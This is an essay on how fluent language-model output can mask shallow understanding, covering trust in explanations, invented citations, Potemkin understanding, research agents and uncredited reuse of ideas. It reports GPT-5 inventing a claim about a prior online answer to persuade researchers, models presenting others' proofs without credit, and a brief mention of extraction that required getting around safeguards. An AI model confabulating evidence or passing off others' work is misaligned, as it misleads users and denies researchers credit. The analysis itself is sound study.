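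Ease of reading is often a reasonable clue that a text is reliable. Familiar statements are easier to take in, and a statement someone has met many times is more likely to be true than a random one. A person who writes clearly about a subject, in the right terms, has usually studied it. Language models weaken the connection between clear writing and study because they can write a polished paragraph about a theory that does not exist, as ChatGPT did with Coward's "dynamic canonicity".

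People also overestimate how well they understand explanations. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes the experiments in which Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil (2002) found this "illusion of explanatory depth". Participants rated from 1 to 7 how well they understood the way 48 things work, such as zippers and can openers. Their ratings fell after they wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them. The overestimate was larger for mechanisms than for facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta. One reason, according to *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding*, is that people who understand what they can observe assume they also understand the underlying mechanism.

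Chatbots could strengthen this illusion. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people may feel they know whatever they can easily get from a search engine or an AI, and may mistake a shallow explanation for a deep one. This is a prediction, not an experimental result, but it fits the original study, where participants discovered the gaps in their knowledge by trying to write an explanation. A person who asks a chatbot to write the explanation skips that step.

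### Longer explanations and misplaced trust

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024, later published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues measured how well people can tell a model's right answers from its wrong ones. Each of the 301 participants saw 40 questions with a model's answers and explanations, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and GPT-4o answered trivia questions.

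The researchers compared these estimates with the models' own probabilities, which the participants could not see. For GPT-4o, they used the "True" probability described earlier. The table gives the AUROC for each, where 0.5 is chance level.

| Model | The model's own probability | People who read its explanation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o | 0.781 | 0.592 |

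Each model therefore had a fairly useful signal of its own errors, but little of it reached the reader. Participants also overestimated how often the models were right. The overestimate may differ in size in everyday use, because Steyvers and colleagues chose questions on which the models' confidence varied widely, and the models got only 50% to 63% of them right. People used to asking a chatbot easier questions would expect it to do better.

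A second experiment, with 179 of the participants, varied the length and wording of the explanations. Long explanations typically had 64 to 115 words and short ones 24 to 34. A third kind, of about nine words, gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am sure". Participants trusted longer explanations more, but the extra text did not help them recognise errors. Their average AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the nine-word replies.

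Participants were also less confident in an answer that began "I am not sure". The researchers then used the results to simulate a model whose wording matched the probability it assigned to its answer. In the simulation, people's estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve, however. Most lacked the knowledge to find a better answer when they doubted the model's. Across the multiple-choice experiments, they agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions.

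Steyvers and colleagues suggest two reasons why models write overconfident explanations. Raters in RLHF tend to prefer long, detailed replies, so training encourages models to write them. Also, once a model has written an answer, the most likely continuation may be text that supports it. The study did not test either suggestion, and the models it used are now old. Its result about length depends on the readers as much as on the models, so newer models would not necessarily change it.

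### What expert reviewers missed

Most of those participants were not experts in the subjects they were judging, and those who thought they knew a subject well judged it no better. Experts have more knowledge to draw on, but they also miss errors in well-presented text. NeurIPS, one of the leading AI conferences, accepted 5,290 papers in 2025. GPTZero, a Canadian company that sells AI-detection software, scanned the references in 4,841 of them. According to *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026), the company found 100 invented citations in 53 papers, about 1% of the total. Three to five expert reviewers had read each paper.

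Some of the invented citations combined parts of several real papers, others added non-existent co-authors to a real one, and a few listed authors such as "John Smith" and "Jane Doe" (Goldman, 2026, *NeurIPS, one of the world's top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers*). NeurIPS had asked reviewers to flag hallucinations. GPTZero has a commercial interest in finding such errors, although its staff checked every one that the software flagged.

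The conference's board replied that a wrong reference does not necessarily invalidate a paper, since an author may have asked a model to format a reference to a real article. That is a fair defence of the research, but it does not explain why nobody looked up the reference before publication.

Invented references have quickly become more common. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) found them in 20 papers (about 0.28%) at language technology conferences in 2024 and in 275 (about 2.59%) in 2025. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) confirmed 3 invented references in the 2025 proceedings of a computing education conference and 17 in the 2026 proceedings. Invented references are still rare, but they often appear among genuine ones, and reviewers are unlikely to notice one outside their own specialism.

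Courts have the same problem on a larger scale. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about AI-generated falsehoods. On 10 October 2026 it listed 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them in the United States, according to Vaquill (2026). Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) counts 574 US cases in the first half of 2026, more than the 526 in all of 2025. It also reports an analysis of 3,609 errors, of which 53% were citations of cases that did not exist, 26% were misdescriptions of real cases, and 20% were false quotations.

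These counts do not measure how often filings contain invented cases. Charlotin explains in *AI Hallucination Cases* that the database covers decisions in which generative AI produced false content, not every fake citation in a court filing. It therefore omits inventions that nobody notices. Hicks (2026) points out in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that most of the cases involve people who represent themselves, so they are not mainly a record of failures by experts.

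In a trademark dispute in New York, the judge found that 14 of the 60 cases cited in a lawyer's brief did not exist. Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026) reports that the lawyer had put the brief through three rounds of AI review but had never checked the citations himself. He kept filing false citations after the court warned him, and the court entered a default judgment against his client.

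Looking up a source can expose an invented citation but not a shallow answer, whose wording may match a textbook exactly.

### Defining a concept and using it

Teachers face a similar problem with students and solve it with exams. Developers often give models the same exams. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) argues that a good result may be weaker evidence of understanding in a model than in a person. The title refers to Potemkin villages, which are façades with nothing behind them.

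An exam can ask only a few questions about each concept, which works for people because they misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. For example, someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables will give the wrong definition, write poems with the wrong pattern and reject genuine haiku, so asking for the definition is enough to reveal the mistake. A model might give the right definition, 5-7-5, and still accept a poem with the wrong pattern.

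| | Gives the definition 5-7-5 | Rejects a 5-8-5 poem |
|---|---|---|
| Person who understands haiku | Yes | Yes |
| Person who believes the pattern is 5-8-5 | No | No |
| Model with Potemkin understanding | Yes | No |

The definition question separates the two people but cannot separate the person who understands haiku from the model.

Mancoridis and colleagues state this formally. Let X be the set of all texts relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions and examples. An interpretation is a function f that labels each text in X as valid (1) or invalid (0), and f* is the correct interpretation. The interpretations that people may hold form a set F_h. A keystone is a smallest set of questions S such that

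if f is in F_h and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*.

By definition, a person who misunderstands the concept gets at least one question in the keystone set, S, wrong. A model has Potemkin understanding if it answers every question in S correctly but its interpretation of the concept, f, differs from the correct one, f*. Each text it mislabels is a "potemkin". The test is valid for models if the interpretations they can have, F_l, are the same as those humans can have, F_h, though it is enough that any misunderstanding a model can have would cause a wrong answer in S.

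To see whether models have such misunderstandings, the researchers tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. They used each concept's definition as the keystone. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time, and in those cases the researchers checked whether the model could also use the concept.

| Task | Example | Potemkin rate | Wrong answers |
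|---|---|---|---|
| Classify | Decide whether two words form a slant rhyme | 0.55 | About 28% |
| Generate | Construct a game in which a given player has a strictly dominant strategy | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit | Fill in the missing part of a haiku | 0.40 | 40% |

The last two columns of the first row differ because the researchers double the error rate there. A model that guesses would classify half the examples correctly, so after doubling, a potemkin rate of 1 means no better than guessing. In one example, GPT-4o clearly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that did not rhyme, and then correctly said that they did not.

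That last step suggests inconsistency more than a fixed wrong idea. To test for it, Mancoridis and colleagues asked models to write an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked them in a separate query which it was. On a scale where 0 is perfect consistency and 1 is chance, scores ranged from 0.03 for o3-mini to 0.64 for GPT-4o, whose two answers therefore conflicted in about a third of cases. In another test, models that had correctly answered an exam question then wrote related questions, answered them and graded the answers. The potemkin rate was 0.62, which means the grade differed from the expected one about 31% of the time.

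The argument depends on the claim that people who can define one of these concepts can also use it. Mancoridis and colleagues support this with examples of mistakes that they think no person who understood the concept would make, but they did not give the tasks to a human comparison group. Students sometimes recite a definition and misapply it. The formal definition is also strict. A single mislabelled text makes f different from f*, but a person who knows what a prime number is may still mistake 51 for one.

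The researchers tried to answer part of this objection by making the keystone harder. They required correct classifications as well as a correct definition, and then counted a concept as understood only if the model also answered ten further questions correctly. Adding keystone questions helped only modestly. But ten out of ten is a demanding standard, since a model with an independent 95% chance of answering each question correctly would get all ten right only 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). The results are best read as evidence that a correct definition is a much poorer guide to whether a model can use a concept than most readers would assume, but they do not show that the model understands nothing.

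### Whether later models still show the gap

That study tested models from 2024 and early 2025, and nobody seems to have published a repeat with current ones. Training models to reason at length had not clearly solved the problem by then. DeepSeek-R1 classified examples better than its non-reasoning relative DeepSeek-V3 (a potemkin rate of 0.47 compared with 0.57) but did worse at editing (0.52 compared with 0.36).

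Later papers on related tasks give mixed evidence. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) tested models on stories that require the reader to work out what a character believes, then changed details in ways that altered the right answer. Newer models handled the changes better than GPT-3 had, and a version of Claude did significantly better with reasoning than without it. Two of the altered stories remained especially hard.

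*Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) tested whether models would detect falsified technical definitions. In 78 cases, both reasoning models accepted a false definition that at least one model without reasoning rejected. One definition described a backup component that takes over after a failure "in a primary element", and the falsified version left out those words. The reasoning models accepted it, while models that took the text more literally flagged it. In other cases, a model identified the problem in its reasoning and then dismissed it. Some of the changes were subtle enough that people might well have missed them too.

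*TuringSpace* (2026) found a similar pattern in visual puzzles. When openly available models started from a wrong belief about the solution, their reasoning questioned it at least once in 89.4% of attempts, but they gave it up in only 7.5%. In one puzzle, a model correctly calculated where a falling block would land and then submitted its original guess. The paper also looked closely at 36 attempts in which a model worked out the correct solution and rejected it. In 86% of them, the model invented an observation, such as a detail that was not in the picture.

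Some models tested in 2026 therefore still showed a gap between stating an idea and acting on it. These studies do not give a rate comparable to the 2025 figures, so it is unclear how much the gap between defining concepts and using them has narrowed.

### Research ideas before and after the experiments

Research proposals are a harder test, because a new idea has no textbook answer. They are also easy to overrate, because an experiment can look promising before anyone has run it. *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024) recruited more than 100 researchers in natural language processing. Some wrote proposals, and others reviewed human and model proposals without knowing which were which. The reviewers rated the model's ideas as more novel than the human ones and slightly less feasible.

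In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, the same team (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) randomly assigned 43 researchers one proposal each to carry out. People had written 19 of the proposals, and a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written the other 24. The researchers could change details of the experiments but not the proposed method. Each spent 103 hours on average and wrote a short paper on the results. Another 58 experts reviewed the papers and code, again without knowing whether a person or the system had produced the idea. The table gives average scores out of 10 for the proposals and the finished projects.

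| Measure | Human ideas, proposal | Human ideas, project | Model ideas, proposal | Model ideas, project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

Scores for the model's ideas fell significantly further than those for the human ideas on all four measures. The evidence that the human ideas ended up better is weaker. If each of the 181 reviews counts separately, the human ideas score significantly higher on everything except novelty. But reviews of the same project are not independent, and if each idea counts once, none of the differences in the final scores is significant.

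The reviewers' comments help explain the fall. When they had only a proposal, they often assumed that the method would work. One wrote that an idea would be exciting enough to publish if the experiments showed a significant improvement. Once they had results, they could see, for example, that an elaborate method that a model had proposed for producing empathetic replies did little better than simply asking for empathy. They also noticed missing comparisons, high costs and weak experimental designs that they had overlooked in the proposals.

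Some proposals had also gained credit for impractical work. The model often suggested hiring native speakers or other experts to judge large numbers of outputs, and the researchers replaced this with automatic scoring in six projects. Si and colleagues left out those six and found that the model's scores still fell significantly further.

The study covers only new ways of prompting language models, and the proposals came from a 2024 model. It also does not isolate the effect of fluency, since reviewers may overrate a proposal because the idea itself sounds promising. Reviewers can also overrate a proposal's novelty if they miss that it copies published work, as experts have since found some model-written proposals do.

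### Agents that could do the engineering

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested newer models on whole projects. They gave an AI agent, a model that can run programs and use the web, the central question of a research paper. The paper was not yet public, so the agent could not look up the findings or have seen them in training. The researchers who wrote the paper then graded the agent's work as if reviewing it for a conference.

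The agents ran Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and access to powerful processors. One studied whether developers can control a model's "persona", and the other tried to detect when data in a table differ from a model's training data. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. The original authors found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas.

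The finished papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had tested ambitious hypotheses on small or artificial datasets and abandoned those hypotheses too soon. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried a few signals that failed and concluded that no useful signal existed. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called this a "proof by example" fallacy.

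The agents also made little use of good criticism. AI reviewers identified many of the flaws that the human experts later raised, including the use of hand-picked examples. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but never started again with a better design. Both runs ended with more than half the budget for model use unspent. As with the definitions and puzzles above, the relevant information was available as text but did not change what the agents did.

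Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, and saw many of the same failures. The evidence still covers only two research questions. The graders knew an AI had written the papers, and they had already chosen their own approach to each question. Both could have made them harsher. Some members of the core team are also known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit, a possible bias the paper discloses. The team plans further tests with stronger models.

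Both experts complained that the prose was dense and hard to follow, so fluency did not hide these failures. They could reject the papers with confidence because they had spent months on the same questions, which few readers of an AI-written report will have done.

AI reviewers cannot simply replace expert reviewers. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites work showing that model-written reviews put too much emphasis on technical validity and less on novelty than expert reviews do.

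### Proofs that a machine can check and few people can read

The best evidence against treating models as mere imitators is that in 2026 AI systems solved open mathematical problems with machine-checked proofs. A proof checker, a program such as Lean, accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed logical rules from axioms or from results it has already checked, so confident wording can't get a flawed proof accepted.

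Someone first translates the problem into a formal language. A person or an AI system then writes a proof in that language, and a small core program checks each step. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the original problem. If its assumptions accidentally contradict each other, for instance, any statement can be proved from them, and the checker will accept a proof that has no bearing on the original problem.

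When the translation is right, a proof of an open problem is hard to dismiss as surface imitation. The checker has tested every step, and there was no complete published proof to copy. The system may still have relied on other people's ideas, and the section on credit disputes covers where those came from.

A system may find a proof by trying a huge number of possibilities and keeping the one that the checker accepts. In 1996, long before large language models, William McCune's program EQP settled the Robbins problem, an algebra question from the 1930s, by searching mechanically through equations. Few people would say that EQP understood algebra. But human mathematicians also try many approaches and discard most of them, so search alone does not make a result shallow. Still, one proof found by search is weak evidence about what the system can do next. A better test would be whether the system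 can use the proof's main idea on a neighbouring problem.

These results are compatible with the failures described above. A model can do well on tasks where a checker rejects every mistake and still be bad at choosing a convincing experiment, for which no such checker exists.

Some of the 2026 proofs are also nearly unreadable. A checker verifies that every step is valid, but the author doesn't have to name the main idea or separate it from routine calculation. For example, a textbook would prove that the sum of two even numbers is even by writing them as 2a and 2b and noting that 2a + 2b = 2(a + b), which shows why it is true. A formal proof can replace this with a single command that calls an arithmetic solver. The checker accepts it, but the reader learns only that the statement is true. In a proof with thousands of lines, even an expert may confirm the theorem without finding out why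 it holds.

A reader who judged by style would therefore accept a model's textbook definition of a concept the model cannot use, and might reject a correct and original proof. Difficult prose does not indicate depth either, as the rejected research papers show.

### Four ways to test an answer

Suppose a council installs speed cameras at the sites that had the most accidents last year, and accidents there fall. A user asks a model why the cameras might not be the cause. The model correctly explains regression to the mean, which is that sites chosen after an unusually bad year tend to have a more ordinary one next. Many statistics textbooks contain that explanation, so repeating it well is little evidence that the model understands it. A reader can test for depth by asking questions that a memorised explanation would not settle.

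A user can test whether a model can use a concept by describing a new situation in a fresh conversation, without naming the concept. To test regression to the mean, for example, the user could describe a restaurant that wins an award after its best year ever and then takes less money the following year. A model that can use the idea should point out that takings might have fallen even if the award did no harm. Well-known examples are less useful because the model may have seen them in training. One right answer is not enough, because the models that Mancoridis and colleagues tested could pass several questions about a concept and fail the next.

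Next, the user can ask when regression to the mean would not apply. Adult height is a good answer because chance barely affects the measurement, so the tallest adults in a town will be about as tall when measured again next year. A model that has learned only the standard explanation may instead give another example of regression to the mean or claim that there are no exceptions.

The user can also change one premise and leave the rest of the story as it was. If the council had chosen the camera sites at random, regression to the mean would no longer predict a fall in accidents, because the choice would not have depended on last year's numbers. A model that has matched the story to a familiar explanation may still give the same answer. The altered theory-of-mind stories used this kind of change. Newer models handle it better than older ones, so the change should be one that the model is unlikely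 to have seen.

**A prediction.** Finally, the user can ask for a figure that could turn out to be wrong. Suppose that sites average 4 accidents a year, the chosen sites averaged 10 last year, and the correlation between one year and the next is 0.5. If accidents vary equally across sites in both years, the chosen sites should average

4 + 0.5 × (10 − 4) = 7

accidents next year without any cameras. A fall to 7 would then be no evidence that the cameras work, while a fall to 5 would leave about 2 accidents per site to explain. The model should also predict that equally bad sites without cameras will fall to about 7, which the council can check in its records.

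*Uncovering Illusions of Understanding* (Heck, 2026) recommends a similar discipline for scientists, whose explanations are always incomplete. Formal models make an explanation precise enough to be shown wrong. Preregistration, which means recording a prediction before collecting the data, prevents anyone from adjusting the prediction afterwards.

All four tests require the user to recognise a good answer, which participants in Steyvers and colleagues' study mostly could not do. It helps to write down an answer before asking the model. A user who can't write one has found a gap in their own understanding, as Rozenblit and Keil's participants did when they tried to explain a zipper.

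## When an idea counts as borrowed

An answer can pass all four of these tests and still take its main idea from someone else. For this to count as uncredited borrowing, four conditions have to hold:

1. The idea matches earlier work in its details, beyond a shared topic or goal.
2. The earlier work reached the model, or the people using it, by some path.
3. The idea is not common knowledge in its field.
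4. The answer does not credit the earlier work for that idea.

One of the best-documented cases comes from *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), a collection of reports by scientists who used the model. Researchers asked GPT-5 about codes whose codewords represent networks of n points. They wanted to know the smallest number of parity checks (rules that certain bits must add up to an even number) needed to exclude every network that consists of a group of points all joined to one another.

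GPT-5 first tried to convince the researchers that the answer was about n. One of its arguments was a confabulated claim that a member of the group had already asked the question on a website and received that answer. When they challenged it, GPT-5 gave a short, correct proof that the code needs at least n/2 checks, rounded down. The researchers then found a construction, without GPT-5's help, showing that n/2 is also enough. They had been curious about the question for years and were excited to have settled it, but soon learned that the mathematician Noga Alon had posted the same result nearly three years earlier, and that GPT-5's proof was exactly the same as his.

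Three of the conditions clearly hold. The proofs match, GPT-5 did not name Alon, and people who had wondered about the problem for years did not know his proof. A path from Alon's paper to GPT-5's answer is likely but unproven. The paper had been online long enough to be in the training data, and GPT-5 Pro named it when the researchers later asked the question in a fresh conversation. But on other attempts GPT-5 set the problem up correctly and derived only a weaker result, which suggests that it was not simply reciting a stored proof.

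The researchers rediscovered their own half of the answer independently, so it was not borrowed. Alon had proved that half too, by a different construction, but they had not seen his paper.

### Five hard cases

In the earlier example, a model proposes a researcher's test for summaries without naming her. Suppose her test is to change five details in a document, ask for a summary of the altered version, and count how many of the changed details the summary gets right. A model that relies on what it learned in training will tend to give the original details.

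If the model calls her test "counterfactual anchoring" and describes it in new words, the two methods still match step for step. In *AI-based fake papers are a new threat to academic publishing* (Times Higher Education), the associate editor of a scientific journal describes handling more than 20 manuscripts that closely followed the structure, methods and even figures of published papers but shared abnormally little text with them. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, asked experts to look for this kind of correspondence in research proposals written by models, and found that the proposals also got past automated plagiarism detectors.

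A model might instead combine her altered details with a second paper's scoring rule and a third paper's method for choosing documents. The combination may be new even if none of the parts is. *GPT-5 for AI-assisted discovery*, a post on John D. Cook's blog, describes an algorithm from ChatGPT that drew on several papers but seemed original as a whole. It makes sense to apply the conditions to each part separately, since whoever devised a distinctive scoring rule deserves credit, while a suggestion to take an average is too common to credit to anyone.

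The third condition decides most cases in which someone applies a standard technique to a new problem. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes running Aletheia, a Google DeepMind research agent, on 700 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that a website listed as open. Aletheia solved problem 1051 with a classical technique, looking only at the later terms of an infinite series and then applying a known criterion. Using a classical technique is not borrowing, and Feng and colleagues could not identify an earlier argument that had directly inspired the solution.

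But the idea that a standard trick will work on a particular problem can belong to a specific person. GPT-5.2 Pro's solution to Erdős problem 205 resembled an informal argument that Wouter van Doorn had posted on the page for that problem. People can also easily mistake a trick from another field for a new one. In its account of a mathematician's work with GPT-5, OpenAI credits the model with finding useful ideas in papers slightly outside his area, which he might not otherwise have found.

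Independent rediscovery fails the second condition, but it is hard to establish that a model's rediscovery was independent. Feng and colleagues used the label "independent rediscovery" for three problems that Aletheia solved correctly and that were later found to have earlier solutions. They searched its reasoning logs to make sure it had not taken the solutions directly from the literature. They acknowledge that this can't rule out an indirect path through intermediate sources or pre-training, and they warn of "subconscious plagiarism". One of the three, problem 397, turned out to be a variant of a question from China's 2012 selection test for its mathematical olympiad team. Since olympiad questions circulate widely online, "rediscovery, path unknown" would be a more accurate label.

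In the last case, the citation is correct but gives too little credit. Suppose the model writes, "Researchers have proposed several ways to evaluate summaries", cites the researcher's paper there, and presents her test as its own two paragraphs later. The reference is real and relevant, but a reader would not learn that the test is hers. The fourth condition therefore depends on whether the credit covers the idea the answer used, and a name in the bibliography may not be enough.

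### Cryptomnesia

People also mistake old ideas they have retrieved from memory for new ideas of their own. Macrae, Bodenhausen and Calvini (1999), in *Contexts of Cryptomnesia*, call this illusion cryptomnesia. In a famous example, recounted in Il Foglio's *Criptomnesia* (2026), the psychiatrist Carl Jung noticed that a passage in Friedrich Nietzsche's *Thus Spoke Zarathustra* followed, almost word for word, a page by Justinus Kerner that Nietzsche had read as a boy.

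Alan Brown and Dana Murphy studied cryptomnesia in the laboratory in 1989. Participants took turns in a group naming members of a category, and later tried to recall their own contributions and think of new ones. According to Plagiarism Today's *Is Cryptomnesia Real?* (2018), they claimed other people's ideas as their own in 3% to 9% of cases. *Eliciting cryptomnesia* (1993) reported substantially higher rates when people alternated with a computer partner in a word-search puzzle.

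According to the review *Claiming hidden memories as one's own ideas* (2013), the leading explanation for why people mistake others' ideas for their own is a failure of source monitoring, the process by which people work out where a memory came from. In later experiments, people who tried to recall a partner's answers often included some of their own, and this mistake made up a larger share of what they recalled than the opposite mistake of claiming the partner's ideas. This pattern fits a failure to remember the source better than a wish to take credit.

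Il Foglio compares this with the training of a language model, which keeps the content and loses the label. The comparison is only partly apt, because a person who read Kerner knew at the time that the page was Kerner's, whereas ordinary training never attaches a source to what a model learns. The person who retrieves the old idea is also the one who feels that it is new. When someone uses a chatbot, the model produces the old idea and the user feels that it is new, as the researchers who worked on the codes did.

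*The Provenance Problem* (Earp, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) describes a closer human parallel. A senior colleague read a paper by Smith in 1975, has since forgotten it, and now passes on its main idea as advice. The person who takes the advice owes something to Smith without having heard of her. Earp and colleagues argue that if a language model gives the advice instead, the problem can become far more common, and there is nobody in between to share the blame, since the model is not a moral agent.

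### Whether plagiarism requires intent

Debora Weber-Wulff, a German plagiarism researcher, holds that plagiarism does not require intent. According to Earp and colleagues, most academic codes of conduct also treat uncredited use as misconduct whether or not the author meant it. Mohammad Hosseini and David Resnik take a similar view of AI in a 2026 commentary. Northwestern University's *Policing Plagiarism of Ideas in Generative AI-Assisted Research Writing* reports that they want definitions of misconduct to cover people who use AI tools. Hosseini acknowledges that a user who does no background research may not know that the tool has plagiarised, but considers the user responsible anyway.

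On the opposing view, plagiarism requires some fault on the part of the person accused. Earp and colleagues argue that an author who gets someone else's idea from a chatbot and unknowingly publishes it has not plagiarised in the conventional sense. The author did not mean to deceive anyone and could not have cited a source they did not know existed. US federal rules on research misconduct fall between the two positions. They define plagiarism without mentioning intent, but a finding of misconduct requires that the person acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly.

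A person can infringe copyright without intending to. In 1976 a US judge ruled that George Harrison had infringed the copyright in an earlier song even though he had copied it subconsciously. But *The Million-Dollar Question of AI-Driven Research* (Im, 2026) explains that copyright protects the way a work expresses an idea, not the idea itself. A scientist whose method reappears in new words therefore has no copyright claim.

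Separating what happened to Smith from what the author did resolves much of the disagreement. Earp and colleagues distinguish two wrongs: one person receives credit without earning it, and another loses credit that she deserves. An author who says that a chatbot supplied the paragraph avoids the first wrong but not the second, because Smith still goes unnamed. None of the four conditions mentions intent because they describe Smith's loss, which is the same whatever the author intended. Whether the author also deserves blame depends on how easily the author could have found Smith's paper. As the risk becomes better known, ignorance becomes a weaker excuse for someone who never searched.

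### Routes into a model's output

The second condition requires a path, and there are four main ones. They leave different kinds of evidence.

| Route | How the idea arrives | Where to look for evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | Training adjusts the model's parameters to fit documents that contain the idea | The training data, which most developers keep private |
| Retrieved documents | A search tool adds a document to the model's input | The log of searches and pages opened |
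| What users type | A user describes the idea, or uploads a draft that contains it | The conversation, and the developer's records of any later training on it |
| People's choices | Someone who knows of the earlier work picks the problem or gives a hint | Prompts, messages and the people involved |

Earp and colleagues discuss the first three and argue that users bear the most responsibility when they supplied the source and the least when it came from training. Retrieval falls in between, because the tool or its user could have traced the idea to its source.

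What users type can affect replies in the same conversation, or the developer can use it to train a later model. The second possibility became a public issue in September 2026, when OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out that data derived from two mathematicians' use of its products had helped improve its models (Datta, 2026, *The AI maths crisis*).

People's choices are the easiest route to overlook because the idea may never appear in the training data or in a document. Il Foglio reports that, in the same dispute, OpenAI started work on the problem after hearing a rumour that the company later traced to the two mathematicians. Learning that a problem may be solvable helps a company decide where to spend its computing budget. But it does not meet the first condition, because a choice of problem does not match anyone's method. A hint such as "try building the solution from two interacting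 vortices" could meet it if somebody else had devised that approach.

### What memorisation research shows

Most of the evidence about the first route concerns memorisation, in which a model stores particular training text in a form it can reproduce. In 2021 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed that suitable prompts could make a language model output passages of its training data word for word, including rare strings that identified individuals. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025) describes the measure that later became common, in which researchers give a model the beginning of a training passage and count the passage as memorised if the model continues it exactly. *ParaPO* (2025) summarises later work by Carlini's group, which found that larger models memorise more and that models more readily memorise text that occurs often in the data.

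By 2025 researchers had extracted entire books from Llama 3.1 70B, a model that anyone can download. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues then tested four commercial models from 2025, whose safeguards are meant to prevent this (*Extracting books from production language models*, 2026). They obtained long, nearly exact passages from some of them, including almost the full text of two copyrighted books from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Most of their experiments recovered 10% of a book or less, even though they had mainly chosen books that Llama was known to have memorised. Some of the extractions required getting around the safeguards. The results show that commercial models store some long texts almost completely, but not how much of an ordinary book or paper a model retains.

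Exact matching also misses some memorised text. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) gives the example of a model replacing a comma in a passage with a semicolon. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) measures how likely a model is to produce any close variant of a passage. In one example, the exact wording had a probability of 0%, but the close variants had a combined probability of 86%.

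Even these broader measures compare wording, and the same idea can be expressed in entirely different words. *FictionalQA* (2025) distinguishes memorising a document from learning a fact in it, and reports that models very often learn facts and styles without memorising any document that contains them. A model could therefore have learned the summary test from the researcher's paper without being able to reproduce a sentence of it, so a failed extraction does not show that the idea was not borrowed.

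A sentence that a model repeats exactly may express something every specialist knows, so copied wording doesn't prove that an idea was borrowed. In an extraction test, researchers give a model the first half of a paragraph and check its continuation against the original. This test has no obvious equivalent for ideas, because a model that completes half of an argument may have remembered the rest or worked it out.

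### Mossel's argument that AI discovery claims license plagiarism

The mathematician Elchanan Mossel draws a strong conclusion from this uncertainty. Mossel (2026), in *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism*, contrasts two accounts of language models. On one, they reason their way to new knowledge. On the other, they retrieve other people's work and present it without credit. His argument has three main steps:

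1. Developers keep their training data private, so nobody outside can check whether a model's "discovery" was already in it. Claims that models reason to new results therefore fail Karl Popper's requirement that a scientific claim be open to refutation.
2. Reproducing someone's scientific work without attribution is plagiarism, whatever process produced it.
3. People who accept by default that models reason will therefore publish retrieved work as new. In practice, the belief licenses plagiarism.

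Mossel also describes how this could happen without the model making a false claim. He writes that when a user asks whether a result is new, a model usually avoids claiming a discovery and replies that it could not find the result by searching. The user then takes this as a sign that the result is new and announces it. Mossel gives no figures for how often this happens. Such a reply deserves little weight, though, because in the codes case the same family of models that gave Alon's proof without his name could find his paper when asked in a different way.

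The first step combines two claims that need separating. One earlier paper is enough to refute a claim that a result is new, and this happens regularly. Feng and colleagues at one point had nine apparently new solutions from Aletheia, and checking the literature reduced the number to five. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) counts the entries on a public wiki about the Erdős problems in which AI worked without significant human help. For about 60 of them, nobody has found comparable literature, and for about 25, somebody found it afterwards. So roughly three in ten of the results that might have passed as new turned out to have comparable literature.

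Nobody can prove that no earlier solution to a problem exists, whether an AI system or a person solved it. When AI systems solved Erdős problem 728, a forum participant with a record of finding overlooked solutions searched for an earlier one and found none. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) reports this search and notes that an earlier solution might still turn up.

Mossel's point about how an idea reached the model is stronger. Outsiders who find a matching paper can't tell whether the model learned from it. If they find none, the idea could still have come from a lecture, a translation or a forum post in the private training data. Kirgis and colleagues partly avoided this problem by using questions from unreleased papers, but the ideas needed to answer them might still have been in the training data.

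The second step depends on the dispute about intent. If plagiarism doesn't require fault, Mossel's description of uncredited reproduction is right, with the exception he makes for common knowledge. If it does, a user who had no reason to suspect a source has not plagiarised, though the source still goes uncredited.

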